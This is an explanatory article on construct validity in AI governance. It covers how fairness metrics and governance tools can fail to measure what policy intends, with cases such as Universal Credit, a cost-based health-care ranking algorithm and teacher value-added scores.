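# Construct Validity in AI Governance: Do Fairness Metrics and Governance Tools Measure What Policy Intends?

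## What is construct validity, and what does it have to do with AI policy?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. The British welfare benefit Universal Credit depends on a claimant's monthly income, which its software calculated by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began with the claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The system then added the payments correctly but wrongly recorded the £2,000 total as the person's monthly income, and cut the benefit for May.

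Human Rights Watch reported the fault, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes it as one of several cases where harm came from a gap between what a system measured and what people took it to measure. Such gaps can easily arise in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. A law or guideline names a goal, such as fair hiring or decisions that people can understand. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so officials and engineers calculate a number from what they can observe and use it in place of the goal. Whether the policy achieves what its drafters wanted then depends partly on how closely the number tracks the goal.

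### The basic terms

In the quantitative social sciences, a *construct* is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, health need or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Operationalisation* is the procedure for making a construct measurable. It often relies on a *proxy*, an observable quantity used in place of the construct, as when a system counts arrests because it cannot count crimes. A *measurement model* is the set of stated assumptions that link the construct to the data.

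A simple example from Jacobs and Wallach concerns socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Call the status *s*, the person's income *i*, and the income on record *î*. Anyone who reads status straight off the income record has assumed two things:

- *s = i*, that status and income are the same thing;
- *î = i*, that the record of income contains no error.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The first fails for an artist with great wealth and a low income. Even if the tax office records the artist's income accurately every year, the figure will understate the artist's status. The second failed in Universal Credit, where officials wanted to know people's income but the software recorded it wrongly.

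The artist's case also shows the difference between validity and *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurement of an unchanged thing gives the same result. The income record is reliable, since it gives the same low figure each time, but it is a poor measure of status. Universal Credit's measure was not even reliable, because the same job at the same wage could come out as £1,000 or £2,000 depending on the day the person claimed. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have found the fault before claimants did if they had varied the starting date and compared the results.

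As a rough statistical analogy, a measure is reliable if its errors vary little and valid if they centre on zero. Taking more readings averages out the scatter but doesn't remove a consistent bias. On dating websites, for instance, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. A man who always adds three centimetres is perfectly reliable, but the average of a thousand of his reports will still be three centimetres too high.

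Anyone can check the man's height with a tape measure, but fairness can't be measured directly. The evidence that a fairness metric works therefore has to be indirect, and validity becomes a matter of degree. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did.

### From mental tests to algorithms

Shaw and Crisp (2011) describe in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* how, for the first half of the twentieth century, testers treated a test's validity as a single statistic, the correlation between its scores and an outside criterion such as later performance. One psychologist wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". But the criterion is also a measurement. If psychiatrists' ratings are the standard for a test of rigidity, somebody has to show that the ratings measure rigidity, and the standard used to show that will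 need to be justified too.

A committee of the American Psychological Association faced this difficulty between 1950 and 1954, while deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, worked out what the term implied in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is at issue whenever no available criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured.

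In their hypothetical example of indirect evidence, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because it might equally measure academic ambition. So the investigator collects more results. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score higher than people without a diagnosis. Correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against the ambition interpretation. No single result settles the question, but confidence grows as the theory of anxiety accounts for the correlations that appear and does not predict any that fail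 to appear.

On this view, a good measure can replace the standard that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Mercury then proved steadier than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why it expands, so people no longer correct thermometer readings by touch.

Over the following decades, validity theorists shifted their focus from tests to how people use the scores. In the 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, so nobody can declare a test valid once and for all. He wrote that a measure can fail in two main ways, by being too narrow and leaving out part of the construct or by being too broad and picking up something else. For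 example, weak readers who know their history may score poorly on a history test written in difficult prose.

Messick also brought the social consequences of testing into validity. Bad consequences count against the validity of a test's use only when they come from a fault in the measurement, such as the difficult prose. When an accurate test reveals a real difference between groups and people suffer for it, Messick regarded the harm as a problem of social policy.

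This part of his theory remains contested. Shaw and Crisp list several critics who accept that consequences matter but want them kept out of the definition of validity and left to ethics and public debate. In the late 1990s, one journal devoted two issues to the dispute. The critics have a point, because whether a number is right is a different question from whether anyone should use it in a given way, and the answers can differ. A regulator who writes a metric into a rule needs to answer both questions, even if only the first is about validity.

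Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to research on algorithmic fairness in 2021, at the field's main computing conference. Computer scientists, they argued, mostly test whether a model predicts well on new data. That test cannot reveal that the model is predicting the wrong thing. They set out a list of questions for checking a measurement, drawn from political science, education and psychology, and on consequences they are stricter than Messick: if using a measurement in some setting would compromise values that people want to uphold, people should not use it there. One of their examples is a kitchen worktop fitted to a person's standing height. The height may be accurate to the millimetre, and the worktop is useless if the person uses a wheelchair. (Messick could reach the same verdict by another route, since he too wanted evidence that a score is relevant to the purpose at hand.)

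Their second argument is that fairness is itself a construct, and an *essentially contested* one, meaning that people hold several conflicting understandings of it. Two fairness metrics that give conflicting results may therefore each correctly measure a different understanding of fairness. In that case, better statistics will not settle which metric to use, because the choice depends on values.

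Jacobs and the information scholar Deirdre Mulligan then made the case to public administrators in *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. Their example is software that sorts the public's comments on a proposed regulation by relevance. The software needs a definition of relevance, and that definition affects which comments officials follow up. Agency staff used to make this judgement visibly, but now it is built into a product, possibly one that an outside vendor designed. Jacobs and Mulligan want agencies to spell out the construct and its operationalisation so that experts and the public can object to them.

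### AI governance tools

The same reasoning applies to the instruments people use to check AI systems. In *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, surveyed these instruments around the world and called them *AI governance tools*. The term covers questionnaires, frameworks, methods and software used to map, measure or manage an AI system's risks, but not laws or regulations. The Forum sorted the tools by what they contain, and the examples here are described as they stood in 2023.

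| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | General information and points to consider | Chile's standard bidding terms for public purchases of AI |
| Self-assessment questions | A questionnaire or checklist | Australia's guide to automated decision-making for government agencies |
| Procedural framework | Steps or a suggested workflow | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
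| Technical framework | Technical methods or detailed testing instructions | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Technical code or software | Code that a user can run | Veritas, from Singapore's financial regulator |
| Scoring or classification output | A score, rating or risk class | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |

Most real tools combine more than one type. AI Verify comes with its own software, and Canada's score comes from a questionnaire. An appendix to the Forum's report adds a seventh type, the catalogue, for collections of other tools. Kaye explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*) that Chile's bidding terms are included because a purchasing form affects which systems a government ends up with, and Chile's form has the agency, rather than the seller, decide which fairness metrics are appropriate. Kaye calls all of this the "implementation layer",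 where people put principles and rules into practice.

Canada requires federal agencies to complete its tool before they automate a decision. In assessing a system for sorting visitors' applications, the immigration department answered yes when asked whether the system would replace human judgement, which added four points to the score. The total put the system at level 2, moderate impact, and the level determines which safeguards an agency must adopt. The construct here is impact on people's rights and well-being, and the weighted sum of answers is its operationalisation. One question of validity is what evidence supports giving this answer four points rather than two or ten.

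Kaye and Dixon propose that policymakers ask this kind of question about governance tools in general, after their review found that some tools recommend measures researchers consider unsuitable. They call this measurement modelling, a term they take from Jacobs and Wallach among others, and reduce it to checking whether a metric or tool measures what the policy aims to achieve. The check applies both to AI systems, which often measure something about people, such as their risk of reoffending, and to governance tools, which measure something about the system, such as its fairness. An unsound tool may certify a bad system that a sound one could expose.

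### Counts and rates

Many fairness metrics are calculated from four counts. Suppose 100 people from one group apply for a job, and 40 of them would do it well. Screening software selects 30 applicants, 24 of whom would do the job well. A *positive* is a person for whom the software predicts a given outcome, here good performance. A prediction is true if it matches how the person would actually perform and false otherwise.

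| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | Selected, would do well | 24 |
| False positives (FP) | Selected, would do badly | 6 |
| False negatives (FN) | Rejected, would do well | 16 |
| True negatives (TN) | Rejected, would do badly | 54 |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the favourable outcome: (TP + FP) / everyone | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the predicted outcome: (TP + FN) / everyone | 40/100 = 0.40 |
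| False positive rate | Share selected among those who would do badly: FP / (FP + TN) | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| True positive rate | Share selected among those who would do well: TP / (TP + FN) | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| Precision | Share who would do well among those selected: TP / (TP + FP) | 24/30 = 0.80 |

A positive prediction can be bad for the person it describes. In a score for the risk of reoffending, the positives are the defendants whom the software marks as dangerous, so a false positive harms the defendant, and those marked negative receive the favourable outcome. The selection rate then has to count negatives rather than positives.

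The rates also constrain one another. In the hiring example, precision times selection rate equals true positive rate times base rate (0.80 × 0.30 = 0.60 × 0.40), because both products give the share of true positives in the whole group. Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot match on precision, selection rate and true positive rate all at once, unless the software selects nobody who would do well.

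Of the five rates, only the selection rate depends solely on the software's decisions. The other four also depend on who would have done the job well, and the employer never sees the 70 rejected applicants at work. Even for the 30 it hires, the employer will often use a supervisor's rating, which is itself a proxy for job performance.

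## How does a policy goal become a number?

When a policy calls for "fair" or "safe" AI, someone has to decide what the word covers, how to detect that quality and which cases to examine. Political scientists face the same decisions when they measure democracy, and Adcock and Collier (2001) sorted them into four levels in *Measurement Validity*. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to AI in *Position*, using the example of a team that wants to know how much a system built on a language model demeans social groups in its text.

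| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings people attach to a term | Any way in which text might demean any social group |
| Systematised concept | The explicit definition that somebody adopts | Chosen groups, such as women and people over 40, and listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease |
| Indicator, or measurement instrument | The procedure that produces scores | Guidelines for the people who count the patterns, and a rule for adding up the counts |
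| Score | The result for one case | The total for one piece of text |

### Who decides, and what can go wrong

Turning the background concept into a definition requires choosing among its meanings. Adcock and Collier point out that "democracy" has many meanings to choose from, unlike "triangle." Scholars disagree, for instance, about whether democracy is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, and some claim that the meaning of the word settles the question. Adcock and Collier find such claims unproductive. They would rather people justify a definition by the purpose it serves and explain it in more than one sentence. They also separate this argument from validity, which for them concerns only whether the scores match the definition. On that view, a fairness score can be a valid measure of a definition that the people it affects would reject.

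Wallach and colleagues want teams to treat the definition as a separate step so that people without technical training, including policymakers, users and members of the groups concerned, can say what they think counts as demeaning text. Disabled people might object, for example, that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". If the definition existed only as code and annotation rules, few of them could find the omission. Even when the team chooses the definition openly, the score doesn't cover any group left off the list.

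Engineers do most of the work of building the instrument. They decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are trained to spot them, members of the groups have experience of them, and crowdworkers are cheapest. Engineers also write the code that adds up the counts, where a bug could leave one pattern out of the total. Somebody also has to choose the text to score, and scores from polite test questions may be a poor guide to what the system writes for real users.

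According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without first defining the concept precisely. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model copies out its training data, which matters in disputes over copyright and privacy. A definition would need to settle whether a run of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) counts as a copy or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. Without one, whoever writes the test makes those decisions.

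Sometimes a law names the indicator. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra obligations. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, warn that the classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture the risk. Their general rule is that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. High marks on Mathematical Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook algebra questions, but on their own are much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

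In practice, data scientists often start from the data instead of the concept. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who typically looked through the records they already had for something that could stand in for the goal. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a heart condition. That proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function. But kidney function was so closely related to the blood measurements in the data that it was no longer clear whether the model was predicting anything.

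Several interviewees had a fixed minimum for accuracy. One used a cut-off of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to decide whether a project should go ahead. They were more flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is probably because validity, unlike accuracy, doesn't come as a single number. But accuracy can mislead. An essay-marking model that did well on the field's usual metric almost never gave the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 or more times trying to get it.

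Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Guerdan and colleagues don't regard it simply as bad practice. Collecting data for a specific purpose is expensive, and some of the improvised solutions were good. Some data scientists also caught faults that accuracy figures would not have revealed. One team's model predicted coeliac disease test results well, but the team then realised that only patients who already looked ill had taken the test. The clinic wanted to screen everybody, so the team dropped the project.

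### Errors that do not average out

A simple equation describes the gap between a score and the thing it is supposed to measure:

measurement = true value + error

Jacobs and Wallach model repeated measurements of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where *h* is the true height, *ĥₙ* is the *n*th reading and *εₙ* is its error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, as is usually assumed, the average approaches *h* as the number of readings grows. If one reading has a typical error of *σ*, the average of *N* readings has a typical error of *σ*/√*N*, so averaging a hundred readings reduces the typical error to a tenth of *σ*.

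Now suppose that the errors in group A centre on some number *b*_A, and those in group B on *b*_B. The random scatter still averages out, but in a large sample this remains:

measured gap between the groups = true gap + (*b*_A − *b*_B)

The number of people doesn't appear in the equation, so measuring more of them can't remove the last term. If both groups have the same bias, it cancels out, and the comparison is right even though every individual figure is wrong. Otherwise, the comparison is wrong too. If men on the dating websites add three centimetres on average and women add one (the figures are invented), a survey of profiles will overstate the difference between the sexes by about two centimetres, and a larger survey will make that wrong answer look more certain.

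Software trained on such figures reproduces the error because its developers have set it to predict the measurement, not the true value. The recorded outcome that the software learns to predict is called a *label*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even a small proportion of wrong labels among members of a disadvantaged group could widen the gap in true positive rates between groups. Adding more people from the disadvantaged group, a common remedy for biased data, could do them more harm than good if nobody checked their labels. Labels that people assign by hand have the same problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each one as a measurement that mixes the property in question with cognitive, social and contextual influences on the person judging it.

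### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of such an error comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The goal is to give the places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Need is also hard to observe, so the developers of one widely used product had it predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Each substitution sounds reasonable, but together they led to a product that predicts which patients will cost the most instead of which would benefit most.

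*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on unusually good data about this product. A large academic hospital provided the software's scores for 2013 to 2015, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' later costs and health records. The main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The software scored each patient on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

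The researchers compared the later outcomes of Black and White patients with the same score. Their costs were roughly equal. At the median score, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes among Black patients at the same score.

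Both results can hold because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the preventive care offered to them when the doctor was also Black.

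Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Jacobs and Wallach round this to 18% and treat it as suspiciously low, but only 11.9% of the sample was Black. The threshold therefore selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients, and a check of selection rates alone would have shown no bias against them. They were under-selected only relative to their need. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

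Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

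| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform respectably by the usual standards, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

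Obermeyer and colleagues themselves give reasons for using cost as the label. The programme exists partly to save money, and predicting cost was standard across the industry. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence suggested that such programmes don't lower costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. So even a manager who cared only about money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Anyone who still prefers total cost disagrees with the researchers about what the programme is for, and statistical tests can't settle that disagreement.

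### A cut-off in dollars

Perfect predictions can still treat two groups unequally. Suppose care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A but $700 in group B, whose members receive less care for the same illness. The software predicts everyone's costs exactly, and the programme admits anyone who will cost at least $7,000. Members of group A then qualify at 7 units of need, but members of group B qualify only at 10.

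| Need | Cost in group A | Admitted? | Cost in group B | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $6,000 | No | $4,200 | No |
| 7 | $7,000 | Yes | $4,900 | No |
| 8 | $8,000 | Yes | $5,600 | No |
| 10 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,000 | Yes |

People in group A qualify at need 7 ($7,000 ÷ $1,000), but people in group B qualify only at need 10 ($7,000 ÷ $700). An administrator who reads every $1,000 as one unit of need will record a group B patient with need 10 as a 7, an error of −3. For a group B patient with need 5, the error is −1.5. The error therefore grows with need and is largest for the sickest people in group B.

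Admitting people by need, with the same cut-off for both groups, would help. If the number of places is fixed, that cut-off will end up somewhere between 7 and 10, and some people in group A will lose their places to sicker people in group B. More data would not help, because the predictions are already perfect, and neither would removing group membership from the data, because the cut-off never used it.

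### What accurate predictions cannot show

The example assumes a known cost per unit of need in each group. An analyst with only the cost records could not work this out. A patient in group B who costs $7,000 might have a need of 10 and receive $700 of care per unit, or have a need of 7 and receive $1,000 per unit, and the cost records would be the same in both cases.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make this point in general form. Let *o* stand for everything on record, including outcomes, and *z* for a hidden trait. Write *p*(*o*) for how often each record occurs, and *q*(*z* | *o*) for a theory of how likely each value of the trait is, given the record. Together they describe records and traits jointly:

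*p_q*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

For any record, the probabilities in *q* add up to one, so summing the right-hand side over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*), whatever *q* is. All of the infinitely many theories of the hidden trait therefore fit the records equally well. Statisticians call such a trait *non-identifiable*.

One of the paper's examples is disease counts. If a health agency records 1,000 cases, it may have detected half of 2,000 infections or a tenth of 10,000 (these numbers are invented). A model could forecast next week's recorded cases very accurately without showing which is true, even though the two possibilities might call for different policies. Neither a longer series of the same counts nor access to the model's code would settle the question.

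This limits what an institution may claim more than what it may predict. Suppose a hiring model accurately forecasts how long people stay in a job. An employer can use the forecast to estimate how long applicants will stay, but a low score is not enough evidence that an applicant lacks diligence, because people also leave when conditions are bad or when they have better offers.

On its own, the equation is too broad an objection. It would count equally against a thermometer, since nobody observes temperature except through its effects. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a trait can become identifiable once there are good reasons to rule out most of the theories. Their example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors have a clinical definition of the disease, and its signs are visible in the picture, so there is a medical reason to read the output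 as a diagnosis. The dispute in each case is therefore about how good the reasons are, and they have to come from knowledge of the subject or from a new kind of evidence.

Obermeyer and colleagues had new evidence from diagnoses and laboratory results. But a count of diagnoses is also a proxy, and improving one proxy doesn't necessarily improve the others. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues showed this in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), using data that Obermeyer's team had released. When they adjusted the cost predictions for race, the racial difference in chronic conditions at a given score shrank only slightly. It shrank much more when they modeled health as a hidden cause of several proxies, including costs and chronic conditions.

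Their model assumes that the proxies are unrelated to one another among equally healthy people. This assumption fails if poor access to care lowers both a patient's spending and the number of illnesses doctors diagnose, and the model may then rate patients with missed diagnoses as healthier than they are. Mukundan and colleagues warn more generally that indicators can agree because they share a bias.

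A decision based on a proxy can also change the proxy's error. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the health-care case and compared patients inside and outside the programme. Among patients whose need was not high, the cost proxy wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled and 37% of the rest. Among patients whose need was high, it missed 13% of those enrolled and 39% of the rest. This is probably because enrolled patients receive closer attention, which costs money. A correction based on the average patient would therefore be wrong for patients already enrolled.

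Sometimes the evidence only narrows the trait down to a range. Mukundan and colleagues then ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range, and they propose that institutions set out this reasoning in a document called a Validity Case. In the invented example, suppose the hospital knows only that a unit of need costs between $700 and $1,000 in group B, and wants to admit everyone with a need of at least 7. A group B patient who costs $7,000 has a need between 7 and 10, so the hospital should admit them whichever figure is right. A patient who costs $4,200 has a need between 4.2 and 6 and should not be admitted. A patient who costs $5,600 has a need between 5.6 and 8, so the hospital can't decide from the cost record alone, and someone will have to examine the patient.

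## Which questions test whether a metric matches its goal?

Jacobs and Wallach's list for checking a measurement has one question about reliability and seven about validity. The questions are easiest to follow when applied to a single measure, and few measures have had as much scrutiny as the scores that many American school districts give their teachers.

A *value-added model* estimates how well pupils should do on a test, given their earlier results, and attributes the difference between their actual and estimated scores to the teacher. The construct is the teacher's effectiveness. One widely used version is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS sells to districts across the United States. Districts have used teachers' value-added scores to decide on pay, tenure and dismissals.

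In simplified form, the main EVAAS model is a sum:

pupil's score = district average + contributions of present and past teachers + error

Each teacher's contribution is weighted by their share of the pupil's teaching time. In an invented example, the district average in fourth-grade maths is 50. A pupil's only third-grade teacher has a contribution of +2. In fourth grade, the pupil spent 60% of the time with a teacher whose contribution is +5 and 40% with one whose contribution is −5. The pupil's expected score is 50 + 2 + (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × −5) = 53. The software works backwards from the scores of many pupils to estimate their teachers' contributions. It treats every teacher as average until there is enough evidence to the contrary.

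| Aspect | Question for the evaluator | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the score stay the same if the construct has not changed? | Repeated measurements | Large swings without a matching change |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | The judgement of people who know the cases | Scores that those people find absurd |
| Content validity: contestedness | Which understanding of the construct does the measure follow? | An explicit definition | Several rival meanings and no stated choice |
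| Content validity: substantive | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | A comparison of the inputs with the definition | Missing or irrelevant inputs |
| Content validity: structural | Does the formula combine the inputs in the right way? | Tests of the formula's assumptions | A simple sum where the real relationship is more complex |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Correlations with those measures | Disagreement that nobody can justify |
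| Discriminant validity | Are the scores picking up a different construct? | Correlations with other constructs | A correlation much higher or lower than theory predicts |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things that the measure leaves out? | Earlier or later outcomes | No relationship, or a different one for each group |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Tests of those beliefs | Expected patterns that do not appear |
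| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Studies of the effects | Damage to values that people want to uphold |

Other lists differ. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues treat content validity as separate from construct validity and add external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings.

### Would the score come out the same again?

Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with about 20 years' experience, scored in the 6th percentile for 2008–09 and got a 96 the following year. The scores came from the city's value-added model, not from EVAAS. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief*, Clifford (2012) recalls teaching the same grade in the same school both years, with the same curriculum and the same types of pupils. Clifford also received a 56 for a second class, taught jointly with a colleague.

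One teacher's experience is weak evidence, and this case became famous through Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book that attacks such models. Resch (2016), in *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, responded that people who build value-added models, as Resch had for Washington and Charleston, already know their weaknesses. But larger studies also find that the scores are unstable. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, reviewed 75 articles from leading journals. The articles largely agreed that a teacher's scores in consecutive years have a correlation between 0.18 and 0.64.

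If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.64, the top of that range, about one in 5,700 teachers at the 6th percentile will reach the 96th or higher the next year. At 0.18, the bottom of the range, about one in 50 will, and in a city with thousands of rated teachers this will happen to somebody every year. At 0.18, the typical gap between one teacher's scores in two successive years is 1.28 standard deviations, not much smaller than the typical gap of 1.41 between two teachers picked at random.

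Researchers agree more on the correlations than on what to do about them. In some of the reviewed articles, researchers consider the scores stable enough to inform personnel decisions because they predict pupils' results three years later. One article compares the scores' stability to that of estimates used for important decisions in health care, real estate and sport, but opposes using the scores for such decisions in their current form. Averaging several years of scores helps, but even with three years of data, one analysis estimated error rates of about 26%, both for flagging teachers who are average and for missing teachers who aren't.

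A teacher's score can change without being faulty, since teachers have good and bad years. Scores can also differ between subjects. Rubinstein (2012), in *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2*, found hundreds of New York teachers whom the model rated both highly effective and highly ineffective in the same year, often because they taught both maths and English. A teacher can be good at one and poor at the other, and EVAAS explicitly allows for that. Clifford's case is harder to explain this way.

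Publishing the uncertainty along with the score guards against some mistakes. Battelle for Kids' *EVAAS Myth Busters*, written for Houston in defence of the system, argues that error bars protect good teachers from a wrong label. It reports that teachers' scores there range from roughly −15 to 15, with standard errors of 1 to 4. A teacher who scores 5 with a standard error of 4 could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 13, so a careful district would not call that teacher better than average. But these error bars cover only chance variation, not consistent bias.

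### An outside test of two hiring products

Outsiders can often test a product's reliability without knowing how it works. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*. They studied Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer job seekers' personality traits from CVs or social media profiles. They tested whether a person's score stays the same when details irrelevant to the job change, as the vendors have to assume it does. They didn't try to settle whether personality predicts success at work.

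*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) gives the longer account of the work. The researchers used material from 94 graduate students and changed one thing at a time. They submitted the same CV as a PDF and as plain text, and with and without the person's LinkedIn URL. They also compared CV scores with social media scores, and resubmitted material later. They correlated the paired scores, treating 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. Because a correlation stays high if everyone's score rises by the same amount, they also checked whether scores had shifted as a group.

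Both products were substantially unstable. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Humantic AI persistently, and often incorrectly, linked people's records to other data. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid testing instrument.

The audit used 94 graduate students, who probably resemble one another more than typical job seekers do. That tends to lower correlations, so the figures might be better in a more varied group. But the lack of variety wouldn't excuse the difference in scores between file formats, which have nothing to do with personality. Passing the audit would not have shown that the products worked, since a reliable score can still be invalid.

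### What goes into the score

Face validity, or whether the scores look plausible, is the least demanding of the seven aspects. Many EVAAS scores will look plausible, because it seems reasonable that good teachers' pupils do better on tests. But Jacobs and Wallach think the year-to-year swings in the scores are implausible.

They treat teacher effectiveness as a fairly uncontroversial construct, but evidence in the review by Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues suggests that it is contested. When school principals judged teachers in confidence, they considered more than test results, and the researchers who interviewed them concluded that "teacher quality" and "teacher effectiveness" were different things. A district that uses one score for both has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to treat them as the same.

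The other two parts of content validity are substantive and structural validity, and both correspond to conditions that a researcher named Pittenger set out in 1917. Pittenger wrote that pupils' results would be the ideal basis for judging teachers if it were possible to measure all the results of teaching (substantive validity) and to identify one teacher's share of them (structural validity). Pittenger thought both impossible at the time.

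EVAAS measures only results on standardised tests. More than 70% of teachers work in grades or subjects that have no value-added score. The tests that exist may cover only the official content for the grade and so miss progress by pupils who are far ahead or far behind.

Isolating the teacher's share depends on the formula. EVAAS adds up the teachers' contributions and leaves everything else to the district average and the error term. It makes no explicit allowance for classmates who affect one another's learning, or for a teacher who does well with some pupils and badly with others. Defenders can reply that a pupil's earlier results already reflect much of what happens outside the classroom, which is reasonable for circumstances that stay the same but not for ones that change during the year. Reardon and Raudenbush (2009) listed six assumptions needed to interpret value-added scores as school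 or teacher effects, and found few if any of them plausible. Only three of the 75 articles in the review examined the internal structure of the scores.

### When agreement means little

One way to check EVAAS is to compare its scores with other judgements of the same teachers. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Across larger groups of teachers, value-added scores correlate only weakly with ratings from classroom observation. One researcher in the review considers the correlation strong enough to be useful in practice. Others say the two methods measure different things and shouldn't be expected to agree.

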